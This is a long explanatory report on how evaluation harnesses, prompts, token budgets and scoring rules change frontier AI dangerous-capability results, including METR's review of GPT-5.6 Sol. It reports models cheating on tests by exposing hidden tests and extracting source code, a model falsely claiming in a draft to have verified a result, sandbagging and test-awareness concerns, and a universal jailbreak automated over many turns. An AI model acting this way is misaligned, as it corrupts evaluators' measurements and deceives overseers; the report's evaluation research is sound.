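*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested each of five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In ReAct, a widely used basic harness, the model alternates between thinking and using tools. In the second harness, the same model acts as a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress. In the third, the model must write a full plan before it gets any tools.

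On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the largest gap between harnesses for Opus falls by half, to 14 points. Both figures exceed the 10 points that Starace had predicted for at least one model. For GPT-5.5 on the same questions, the largest gap was 6 points.

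No harness was best for every model. On the easier questions, planning first gave GPT-5.5 its best result, 85%, and gave Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 its worst, 23%. On the harder questions, Opus, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, gained the most from the structured harnesses, although Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on the harness. Developers therefore can't count on the choice of harness mattering less as models improve.

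The ReAct harness had a different web tool from the other two and no text editor, so part of its disadvantage may come from the tools. Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning to control costs, so the exact gaps might be different in the settings people normally use.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) made a much larger comparison, but of safety behaviour rather than dangerous capability. It tested whether models gave biased answers, repeated common falsehoods, agreed with users to please them, or misjudged which requests to refuse. Gringras collected 62,808 observations from six models in four configurations and analysed 60,112 after exclusions. The exclusions included 2,000 answers that came from an older Gemini model than the one under test, which shows the need to check that the right model is answering.

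With a direct question and no harness, 75.9% of answers were safe. The three harnesses changed that average as follows:

| Harness | How it works | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model can use a few simple tools before answering | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | −7.3 |

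The changes for ReAct and multi-agent are within 2 points of zero, the margin Gringras chose in advance for treating two configurations as equivalent. The map-reduce estimate has a 95% interval from −8.1 to −6.4.

These averages combine opposite effects on different models. On the questions about pleasing the user, map-reduce changed the overall score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An evaluator who tested this harness on Llama and assumed the result applied to Opus would have wrongly expected Opus's score to rise.

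Much of the average loss came from how map-reduce passed on the questions rather than from a change in the models' behaviour. Most questions were multiple-choice, and when the harness split them up, it usually left out the answer options. In 150 traced cases, 75 of the original questions showed signs of having options, but at most five of the inputs did at any one stage of the split-up work. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none.

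Gringras also tested how much the results depended on choices in the analysis, such as which models and benchmarks to include. In 74% of 384 reasonable combinations of these choices, the multi-agent harness appeared to improve safety by a statistically significant amount, although the main analysis found a slight decline. The decline in safety under map-reduce was significant in all 18 combinations of the narrower main set. Gringras had used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software, which might have favoured that model, but the average decline under map-reduce was still 5.6 points when Opus was excluded.

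A developer can't use the study to estimate how much a harness would change a score on a bioweapons or cyberattack test. But the results are a reason to test each combination of model and harness that matters to a decision, because Opus and Llama answered the same questions in the same harness, and no average across models would have predicted either result.

### How the prompt changes the score

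Prompts can affect scores as much as the harness does. In another part of the study, Gringras kept the number of steps the same and changed only the instructions for reviewing an answer. Strongly worded instructions to look for bias made all six models less accurate on the bias questions, with drops ranging from 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mistral Large 2. Some models seem to have changed correct answers to wrong ones during the review. Evaluators can't assume that adding "check your work carefully" to a prompt will help.

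The format of a question also affects scores. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, five models averaged 85.4% when they could choose from a list of answers and 76.2% when they had to write their own. With a cut-off of 80%, the average would pass only in the multiple-choice format. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since a program marked the multiple-choice answers and another model marked the written ones.

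Estimates of format effects are unstable. An earlier summary of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported that scores on the bias questions were 16.2 points higher with written answers than with multiple choice. The October 2026 version reports a gap of 4.8 points. The written-answer score is 99.2% in both, but the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%.

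A prompt can also disable the harness. When Gringras tried a more elaborate harness with GPT-5.2, the benchmark's restrictive instructions stopped the harness from working as designed in all ten cases. A report that named this harness would have been accurate but would have misled readers about what the model could use. Evaluators can catch such problems by reading a sample of full transcripts before they trust the scores.

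### A fixed harness or the strongest one

No single harness suits every purpose, so OpenAI recommends starting from the claim that the evaluator wants to make. Its May 2026 post matches three claims to three choices of harness:

| Claim | Suitable harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain type of task when given its best chance | The strongest credible one, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | The full setup, its cost, and why it is a fair stand-in for the claimed capability |
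| One system outperforms another | One shared harness, or a set of standard ones chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared setup and its known limitations |
| Safeguards hold against a certain kind of attack | One built to produce the strongest credible attack by the relevant adversary | The safeguards tested, the method of attack and the effort allowed |

A fixed harness is the right choice for tracking progress over time. If evaluators change the harness whenever they test a new model, they can't tell how much of the gain came from the model. METR uses a small set of standard harnesses to measure *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR moved its tests to new software, it reported the change and retested models.

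But a fixed harness may suit one model's training better than another's, as Starace's results suggest, and a shared harness from one developer might favour that developer's models. OpenAI suggests Codex, its own open-source coding agent, as a possible shared harness for comparing coding systems. Others can inspect Codex, but it would be sensible to include a harness from outside OpenAI too.

To show that a model is below a capability threshold, a developer needs to use the strongest credible harness, because a model can fail a test due to weak elicitation even when it has the capability. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" when the claim is about capability. A fixed harness can still show that a model has reached the threshold, since a genuine success demonstrates the capability whichever harness was used.

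It is hard to know when to stop looking for the strongest harness, because evaluators can always try one more prompt or tool. They can also tune a harness so closely to the test that it is of little use elsewhere, or give the model hints that an attacker wouldn't have. The definition of "credible" has to exclude such help. Evaluators can guard against accidental tuning by developing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring on another.

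At a minimum, developers should test a model in their own products, because they can hardly claim that it lacks a capability if customers can bring it out with those products. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models through Codex at least once, because people are likely to use that interface. The same reasoning applies to settings that a developer sells separately. OpenAI (2026) treats most safety results for GPT-5.5 as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computing power in parallel, but it tests Pro separately where the setting could materially change the risk.

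Beyond the minimum, Starace suggests an easy check: running the test in at least one other harness. If the score hardly changes, that is mildly reassuring, though both harnesses could lack the same feature. If it changes by 20 points, the first score was not an upper limit, and the developer should try more harnesses before ruling out any capability. The developer should base that decision on the highest valid score, because averaging it with the lower ones would hide the capability again.

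### When a refusal looks like a failure

A model may also score poorly because it refuses the tasks. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many tests of dangerous capability consist of such requests. If the scorer counts refusals as failures, the score reflects both the model's ability and how often it refuses.

Refusals can make a more capable model look weaker than an older one. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for Sol. Suppose that both models refused tasks in a capability test at those rates, and that Astra could solve 80% of the tasks it attempted and Sol 50%. Astra would score about 7%, a third of Sol's score of about 21%.

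Developers test a *helpful-only* model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Evaluators without access to one should at least report how many attempts were affected by refusals. Removing refused tasks from the total is a poor substitute, because a model may most often refuse the most dangerous tasks, which are the ones that matter to the threshold.

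The right model for testing safeguards is the released one, with all its safeguards in place. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 this way. According to OpenAI, the institute's experts found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that got past the model's refusals on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that applied the method automatically and kept it in place over many turns. A test with one-off prompts would not have shown how much damage the method could do.

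Keeping the two tests separate prevents double counting. If a developer reports a low capability score that is partly due to refusals, and then argues that refusals will also stop attackers, it has relied on the same protection twice, and a jailbreak would undermine both claims.

### When testers' efforts limit what others can do

When a developer's testers can't make a model do something, the developer wants to conclude that nobody else will. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, sets out when that conclusion is justified. The testers stand in for the attackers, so they have to be at least as capable, which depends mostly on each group's labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled.

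The argument works best for thresholds about novices and small groups. It is much weaker for thresholds about states, which can employ more specialists than a developer's test team has and give them more time. Testers' numbers also matter less than whether they have the skills the threat requires, since a team of good programmers may be a poor substitute for an attacker who knows virology.

The step also assumes that the model and everything around it stay the same. But outside users improve their harnesses, and with millions of users, somebody may find a method that the testers missed. Redwood Research responds that testers can keep up with a lone attacker because they can read published methods too. But the developer then has to repeat the tests as methods improve, or forecast how much the improvements could add to the model's capabilities.

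Retesting works only while the developer controls the model and can respond to a new danger by restricting access or strengthening the safeguards. Once the developer publishes the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't take them back, and anyone with a copy can modify the model. The developer's test team should then be compared with all the researchers who might improve the model in the coming years. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a team to match "the entirety of the ML research community".

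Even an excellent test team may fail if the model is deliberately underperforming. Helpful-only training should remove a general reluctance to do harm if it includes some dangerous tasks, but it may not remove sandbagging limited to a few important tests. Developers can respond by training the model on tasks like those in the test, rewarding it for doing its best. But if they have ten dangerous tasks and train on five, the model could still underperform on one of the other five.

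OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to its release being blocked or to developers removing its knowledge. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which is good evidence against sandbagging in this test. However, in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model that recognises such a test might behave well for that reason.

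Another approach is to test the elicitation method itself. Researchers train a model to hide an ability, then see whether a second team can recover it using the methods planned for the real evaluation. If the team fails, those methods are too weak to rule anything out. If it succeeds, the result is encouraging but limited, because the researchers knew what the model could do before they trained it to hide the ability, whereas nobody has yet seen the highest ability of a new model.

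## Setting the token budget

A harness can stop a model too early even if it provides every tool the model needs. To keep tests affordable, evaluators cap each attempt by tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), turns, time or money. An attempt that reaches the cap usually counts as a failure, even if the model was one step from finishing. Researchers call the improvement from letting a model use more computing power during a task *inference scaling*, and usually measure that power in tokens.

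### Why success rises with the budget

A model can't finish a task with many steps if it runs out of tokens halfway. A larger budget also lets it drop an approach that isn't working, try another and check its work. The gains tend to be largest where the model can test whether its solution works, for example by running its code or trying out an attack.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the number of tokens a model needs for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, it uses the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens a model needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Tasks of similar length vary a lot in the tokens they need, but the trend means that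 a low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Such budgets sound enormous partly because of how evaluators count tokens. Each time the harness sends the conversation back to the model, the model rereads all of it, which uses more tokens. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, an attempt of 100 steps uses about 10 million, although the conversation is only 200,000 tokens long by the end. An evaluator who counts only the text the model writes will report a far smaller number for the same attempt, so two budgets are comparable only if both evaluators say which tokens they counted.

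### How to build a success curve

A *cumulative success curve* shows what share of attempts have succeeded by each point in the budget. The evaluator runs every attempt up to a high cap and records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The height of the curve at a budget of *t* tokens is then:

*S*(*t*) = (attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens) ÷ (all attempts)

Suppose a model makes five attempts. Three succeed, after 1 million, 4 million and 30 million tokens, and two fail. The model's success rate is 20% with a budget of 2 million tokens, 40% with 10 million and 60% with 50 million. One set of long runs therefore also gives a score for every smaller budget.

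*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, recommends this method because it compares the same runs at different budgets, so luck can't make one budget look better than another. But a model told it has a small budget might plan differently, so METR (2026) warns that a curve taken from long runs can differ from the results of separate runs at each budget. METR says it is unclear how large the difference is. The problem affects the high end of the curve less, because there the model did have the full budget.

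### What AISI and Irregular found

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to run models for long, because many stopped improving early in an attempt. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that this had changed for cyber tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation ran some of its private tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction or a similar method.

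The recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. The older models also benefited, but less. The success rates AISI measured rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many tokens as the one before.

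The long runs were still cheap. AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Total costs grow because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI concedes that its samples were big enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

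### A cut-off crossed at 14 million tokens

AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. In such a case, the choice of token budget can change whether the model is judged to have crossed a capability threshold.

Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens multiplies the budget by 25, which is about 4.6 doublings. If every doubling adds the same amount, each adds 25 ÷ 4.64, or about 5.4 points. The success rate in per cent at a budget of *T* million tokens is then:

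*s*(*T*) = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(*T* ÷ 2)

Suppose the developer has set a cut-off of 20%. The model has to gain 15 points, which takes about 2.8 doublings, so it crosses the cut-off near 14 million tokens. An evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens gets 17.5% and reports that the model is below the cut-off, while one who stops at 15 million gets almost 21% and reports that it is above.

A decision-maker who saw only the score at 10 million tokens might think the model was safely below the cut-off. The curve would show it gaining 5.4 points per doubling and needing only 2.5 more. The straight-line formula can't hold forever, since no success rate can exceed 100%, but it doesn't have to hold far beyond 10 million tokens to change this decision.

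### Where extra tokens help and where they don't

AISI and Irregular tested only cyber tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked at other fields. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. All the models used the same ReAct harness with compaction and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, though an attempt ended early if a model kept submitting the same answer. Each model tried each task ten times. In five attempts, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the harness had saved its answer.

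The team compared success at the budgets that other evaluators typically use with success at its own much higher caps:

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
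| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

The two large gains are rough averages, each with a stated spread of more than 10 points either way, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models learned whether their answers were correct and 8.3 when they did not.

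Evaluators already allow up to 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, so the study measured less than one further doubling. The tiny gain it found there does not show that tokens are unimportant in software engineering. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Both results can be right because they start from different budgets.

On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the small budget that evaluators normally use. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or that the scoring or the harness may have hidden any improvement. When they split the same total budget into ten shorter attempts and required only one good answer, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. The same split added less than 3 points on FrontierMath. A model that stops improving in one long attempt may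 therefore still do better with many short ones.

Newer models usually gained more from large budgets. They solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, though the drop in tokens used per solved task was less consistent. A developer that keeps the same token cap from one model to the next may therefore miss more of each new model's ability.

A larger token budget does not always improve results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, compared caps of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens. The larger budget made a negligible difference to success on Cybench, a set of cyber tasks, though the comparison covered only one model and one doubling. In the later tests for *Beyond Success Rate*, success on Cybench rose with the budget, but by very different amounts for different models. On a benchmark of cyber *defence*, extra spending brought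 no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some other models. As with harnesses, evaluators have to measure the effect for each model and type of task.

### Checking whether the score has levelled off

If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth at the cap from the last doubling:

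*g* = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Dividing by log₁₀(2), which is about 0.30, converts the gain from one doubling into the gain from a tenfold increase at the same rate. The team treats growth below 1 point per tenfold increase as weak. In AISI's hypothetical example, *g* would be about 18, which would not support a claim that the model had levelled off.

By this measure, all ten models that AISI tested on its capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden string, were still improving at 50 million tokens. Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were also still improving at its cap of 100 million tokens. The other two levelled off: Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

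The 1-point rule is a convention for describing curves, and it is too sensitive to chance to base a safety decision on. The capture-the-flag results come from 71 tasks with five attempts each, or 355 attempts per model. One success in the last half of the budget gives a *g* of 0.9, which counts as weak growth, and two give 1.9, which counts as continued growth. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts per model in each condition, a single late success gives 5.5. An evaluator should report the number of late successes along with *g*, and look at more than one doubling.

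The formula also can't detect progress that begins beyond the cap. If evaluators had stopped The Last Ones at 20 million tokens and counted only completed attacks, every model would have scored zero at both 10 million and 20 million. With no growth between the two, the models would have seemed to have reached a firm limit. Partial scores reduce this problem because they show whether a model is getting further into the attack.

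### How the budget changes the apparent speed of progress

Developers also use test results to estimate how soon a later model might reach a threshold, and that estimate depends on the token budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the time horizon at an 80% success rate, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

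AISI later compared token budgets for models released over the past year and found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and 40 to 50 days at the larger. The 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period, so it is fairer to compare these two ranges with each other than with that estimate.

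The larger budget also raises the starting point, increasing the estimated horizon for the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14. Suppose a developer plans to act when the horizon reaches 16 hours. At 2.5 million tokens, the best models are three doublings away, which would take about seven to nine months. At 50 million tokens, they are less than a fifth of a doubling away, which would take about nine days. A developer that tests every six months would have time for another round of tests on the first estimate but not the second.

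The 14-hour figure is shaky because it depends heavily on a few long tasks. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI wrote then that, without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon. Its later estimate uses a statistical fit that can produce a number despite those high success rates.

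According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research also estimated that a fivefold increase in the token budget more than tripled the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex, from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. Those figures are for a 50% success rate, so they can't be compared directly with AISI's.

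AISI kept the low cap to compare old and new models on the same terms, and so that the best models would still fail some tasks. A small budget, like a fixed harness, is suitable for tracking a trend but not for ruling out a dangerous capability. AISI now tests at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks.

### Choosing a budget

The most direct way to set a token budget is to raise it until the results stop improving. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point at which a model's *reach*, the hardest tasks it can solve, stops rising. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance eventually levels off for models from every period it examines, but that the largest useful budget grows over time. Developers therefore need to repeat the check for each new model.

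Sometimes the curve doesn't level off within any budget the evaluator can afford. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and the solutions kept improving throughout. In the later stages, each tenfold increase in tokens improved them by no more than the previous one had. If a dangerous-capability test behaves similarly, the evaluator can extend the last part of the curve as a straight line, with tokens on a logarithmic scale, to get a cautious estimate of the score at higher budgets. That would be unsafe for a test like The Last Ones if the evaluator counts only complete successes, because the score can stay at zero and then jump.

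Irregular proposes another guide, *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at very small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as successes appear, then rises again as the evaluator pays for long runs that still fail. AISI suggests looking for the lowest point, where an evaluator can learn a lot without overspending.

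That point can be a poor budget for testing a threshold. The table below applies the earlier formula to AISI's hypothetical model, assuming tokens cost 20 cents per million and every attempt uses its full budget.

| Budget in tokens | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | $0.30 | $11 |
| 3 million | 8% | $0.60 | $7 |
| 14 million | 20% | $2.80 | $14 |
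| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $33 |

Cost per success is lowest at a budget of about 3 million tokens. A developer that chose this budget would measure a success rate of 8% and conclude that the model was far below the 20% cut-off. But an attacker who wants to break into a bank would hardly care whether a success costs $7 or $33. Cost per success helps judge who could afford an attack, but its lowest point is little help in estimating the most that a model can do.

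The threshold often implies who the attacker is, and the attacker's resources should set the minimum budget. For a threshold about lone attackers, $1,000 would pay for around 100 attempts at the average cost AISI reported in March. A threshold about states calls for a much larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting both ends of the curve, because the low end shows what people with few resources could do and the high end shows what well-funded groups could do.

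Long attacks cost more, and estimates of the price differ widely. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) puts one run of AISI's cyber-range evaluation at $3,000 to $5,000 for a frontier model, whereas McFadyen and colleagues list about $80 for an earlier evaluation on The Last Ones. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. At that success rate, a completed attack would cost about $17,000 if each attempt cost $5,000, which is too much for many lone attackers but not for a criminal group. If each attempt cost $80, a completed attack would cost about $270, which almost anyone could pay. Evaluators who argue that an attack is too expensive therefore need to publish their own costs.

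### Do large budgets exaggerate the danger?

One objection to testing with an unlimited budget is that a model will eventually succeed at almost anything if it has enough tries, so every model would cross the threshold. METR quotes a version of this objection from Kapoor and colleagues, who point out that the success rate of AlphaCode, an early programming system, rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A success on the millionth try does not prove that a model is a practical threat.

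The objection is a good argument against unlimited budgets, but AISI and Irregular found that recent models solved additional tasks in runs that cost tens of dollars, which an ordinary criminal could afford. A cap below that level would understate the practical danger. As tokens get cheaper, attackers will be able to afford larger budgets.

A stronger version of the objection is about failed attempts rather than money. AISI's cyber ranges are small, undefended networks, and the model starts with access to them. In a defended network, hours of trial and error might set off an alarm and get the attacker locked out. Extra tokens would then help less than the curve suggests. Detection matters less for finding flaws in software, because an attacker can practise on a private copy.

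Telling the model whether each answer is correct causes a similar problem, because an attacker may not have that feedback. It is realistic for a break-in, where the attacker can see whether it worked, but much less so for a plan to make a biological weapon, where checking a single step might take weeks in a laboratory. For such tasks, the curve without feedback better indicates the practical danger.

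These points favor a realistic budget and realistic conditions, and a low default cap provides neither. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Brown proposes plotting models' performance against computing power and updating preparedness frameworks to allow for "realistic high-compute use". If the curve is published, people who disagree about the attacker's budget can each read the score at the budget they think is right. Many developers and evaluators don't yet publish enough information for this. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on their seven benchmarks, and 42 did not state a token limit.

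## Deciding what counts as a success

Every success rate depends on which attempts evaluators decide to count as successes. A model may find the answer in a hidden file, refuse to start, fail a task that nobody could pass, or fail on purpose. Evaluators can score such a run as a success or a failure, or leave it out, and their choice can move a score across a cut-off.

### From raw attempts to a score

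METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how one evaluator decides what counts as a success. METR runs a model six times on each of its software tasks, for about 1,000 runs in total. Staff, language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve *cheating* (also called reward hacking), which means gaining credit by exploiting a test's flaws or breaking its rules. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. METR calculates the time horizon after this review.

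For a simple success rate, suppose there are *n* runs, with *s* clear successes and *d* disputed runs. The score is:

- *s* ÷ *n* if the disputed runs count as failures
- *s* ÷ (*n* − *d*) if evaluators leave them out
- (*s* + *d*) ÷ *n* if they count as successes

If 45 of 100 runs are clear successes and 20 are disputed, the score is 45% when disputed runs count as failures, 56% when they are left out and 65% when they count as successes. Only the first score is below a 50% cut-off. Leaving the disputed runs out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others, which is unlikely if the model cheats mostly on the hardest tasks or refuses the most dangerous ones.

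The direction of the error depends on the problem:

| Problem | Score if nobody corrects it | Usual correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Too high | Count the run as a failure |
| Refusal | Too low | Count it as a success, leave it out, or test a model that doesn't refuse |
| Unsolvable task, or one that rejects correct answers | Too low | Repair or remove the task |
| Task that accepts wrong answers | Too high | Repair or remove the task |
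| Answer that the model saw in training | Too high | Use a new or private task |
| Sandbagging | Too low | None once the run is over |

Evaluators also have to choose which runs to review. Checking only the successes for cheating can only lower the score, while checking only the failures for broken tasks will mostly raise it. A developer that hopes to avoid extra safeguards has a reason to look harder at the successes, so it should set the scoring rules before it sees the results and review a sample of both successes and failures.

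### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.4's successes initially implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. In spring 2026, METR's human reviewers found that some of those successes came from cheating, which lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. If the threshold had been 10 hours, the review would have moved the model from above it to below it.

The effect was much larger in June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR ran its usual software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed a task's secret tests. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

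METR calculated the time horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | Against a hypothetical 40-hour cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. METR's original data showed the time horizon doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, changing the scoring rule can shift the figure as much as a year and a half of progress would.

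Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been among the most informative, so the interval became very wide. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

Even the strict rule depends on how much cheating the reviewers catch. Any cheating they miss still counts as success, so 11.3 hours could overestimate what Sol did without cheating. It could also underestimate what Sol can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to finish without one.

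### Why METR still judged Sol to be below Critical

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that those models were well short of automating AI research.

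That assumption was reasonable because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most real work depends on context and on results that a program can't score. Even a very long time horizon on such tasks would not prove that a model could run a research programme.

OpenAI's own results also suggested that Sol was some way from Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed Sol below even the High level for self-improvement. Sol had become better at fixing bugs from real OpenAI experiments but still solved only some of the difficult ones. It substantially improved a small training run, although OpenAI warned that this didn't show it could design and operate a full-scale one. When asked to improve other models by training them further, Sol often relied on a narrow set of strategies.

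The argument from the trend is weaker. A trend predicts what the next model will probably be like, but a main purpose of testing is to catch a model that departs from it. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and could cite this measurement as an on-trend improvement when it judged the model to be low-risk. Sol had no such measurement, so the argument had to rely on the trend instead.

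Later evidence has made that substitution look riskier. In November 2026, METR studied progress inside Anthropic and found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The newsletter adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The study concerns a different company and includes unreleased models, so it doesn't show that METR misjudged Sol. But it weakens the general argument that a model with an unusable score is probably close to the old trend.

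Other results from the same month support METR's conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest tests of public models, which included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. If models still couldn't design useful evaluations in November, it is hard to believe that Sol could have replaced a research team in June.

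METR was probably right about Sol, mainly because the Critical threshold is so demanding. The same reasoning would be much less convincing for the High threshold, or for a later model close to Critical, because an unnoticed jump of one or two doublings could change the conclusion.

### OpenAI's right to review the evaluation

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR says both sides had an informal understanding that the review was to check for confidential information. It also says it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

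The judgement about the Critical threshold relied partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied, so OpenAI may have been able to block its publication. If METR had used the same kind of evidence to conclude that Sol was dangerous, the public might never have read that conclusion. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". There is no sign that OpenAI abused its position, and it repeats METR's complaint about cheating in its system card. Even so, decision-makers should give a reassuring report less weight if the developer could have blocked publication of an alarming one.

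### Does a cheating run show the capability?

The case for counting a cheating run as a success is strongest for cyber thresholds, because attackers don't have to follow rules and extracting hidden code from a test environment may take some of the same skills as a real attack. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* refers to recent security incidents in which agents cheated or hacked in pursuit of their evaluation goals. If a model breaks into a real system, that demonstrates hacking ability even if the model did it to improve its test score.

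The case for counting cheating as a failure is stronger for automated research. Copying an expected answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out, and an open research question has no hidden answer to copy. A habit of cheating would also make a model a worse researcher. OpenAI describes a case in which Sol edited an internal research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't.

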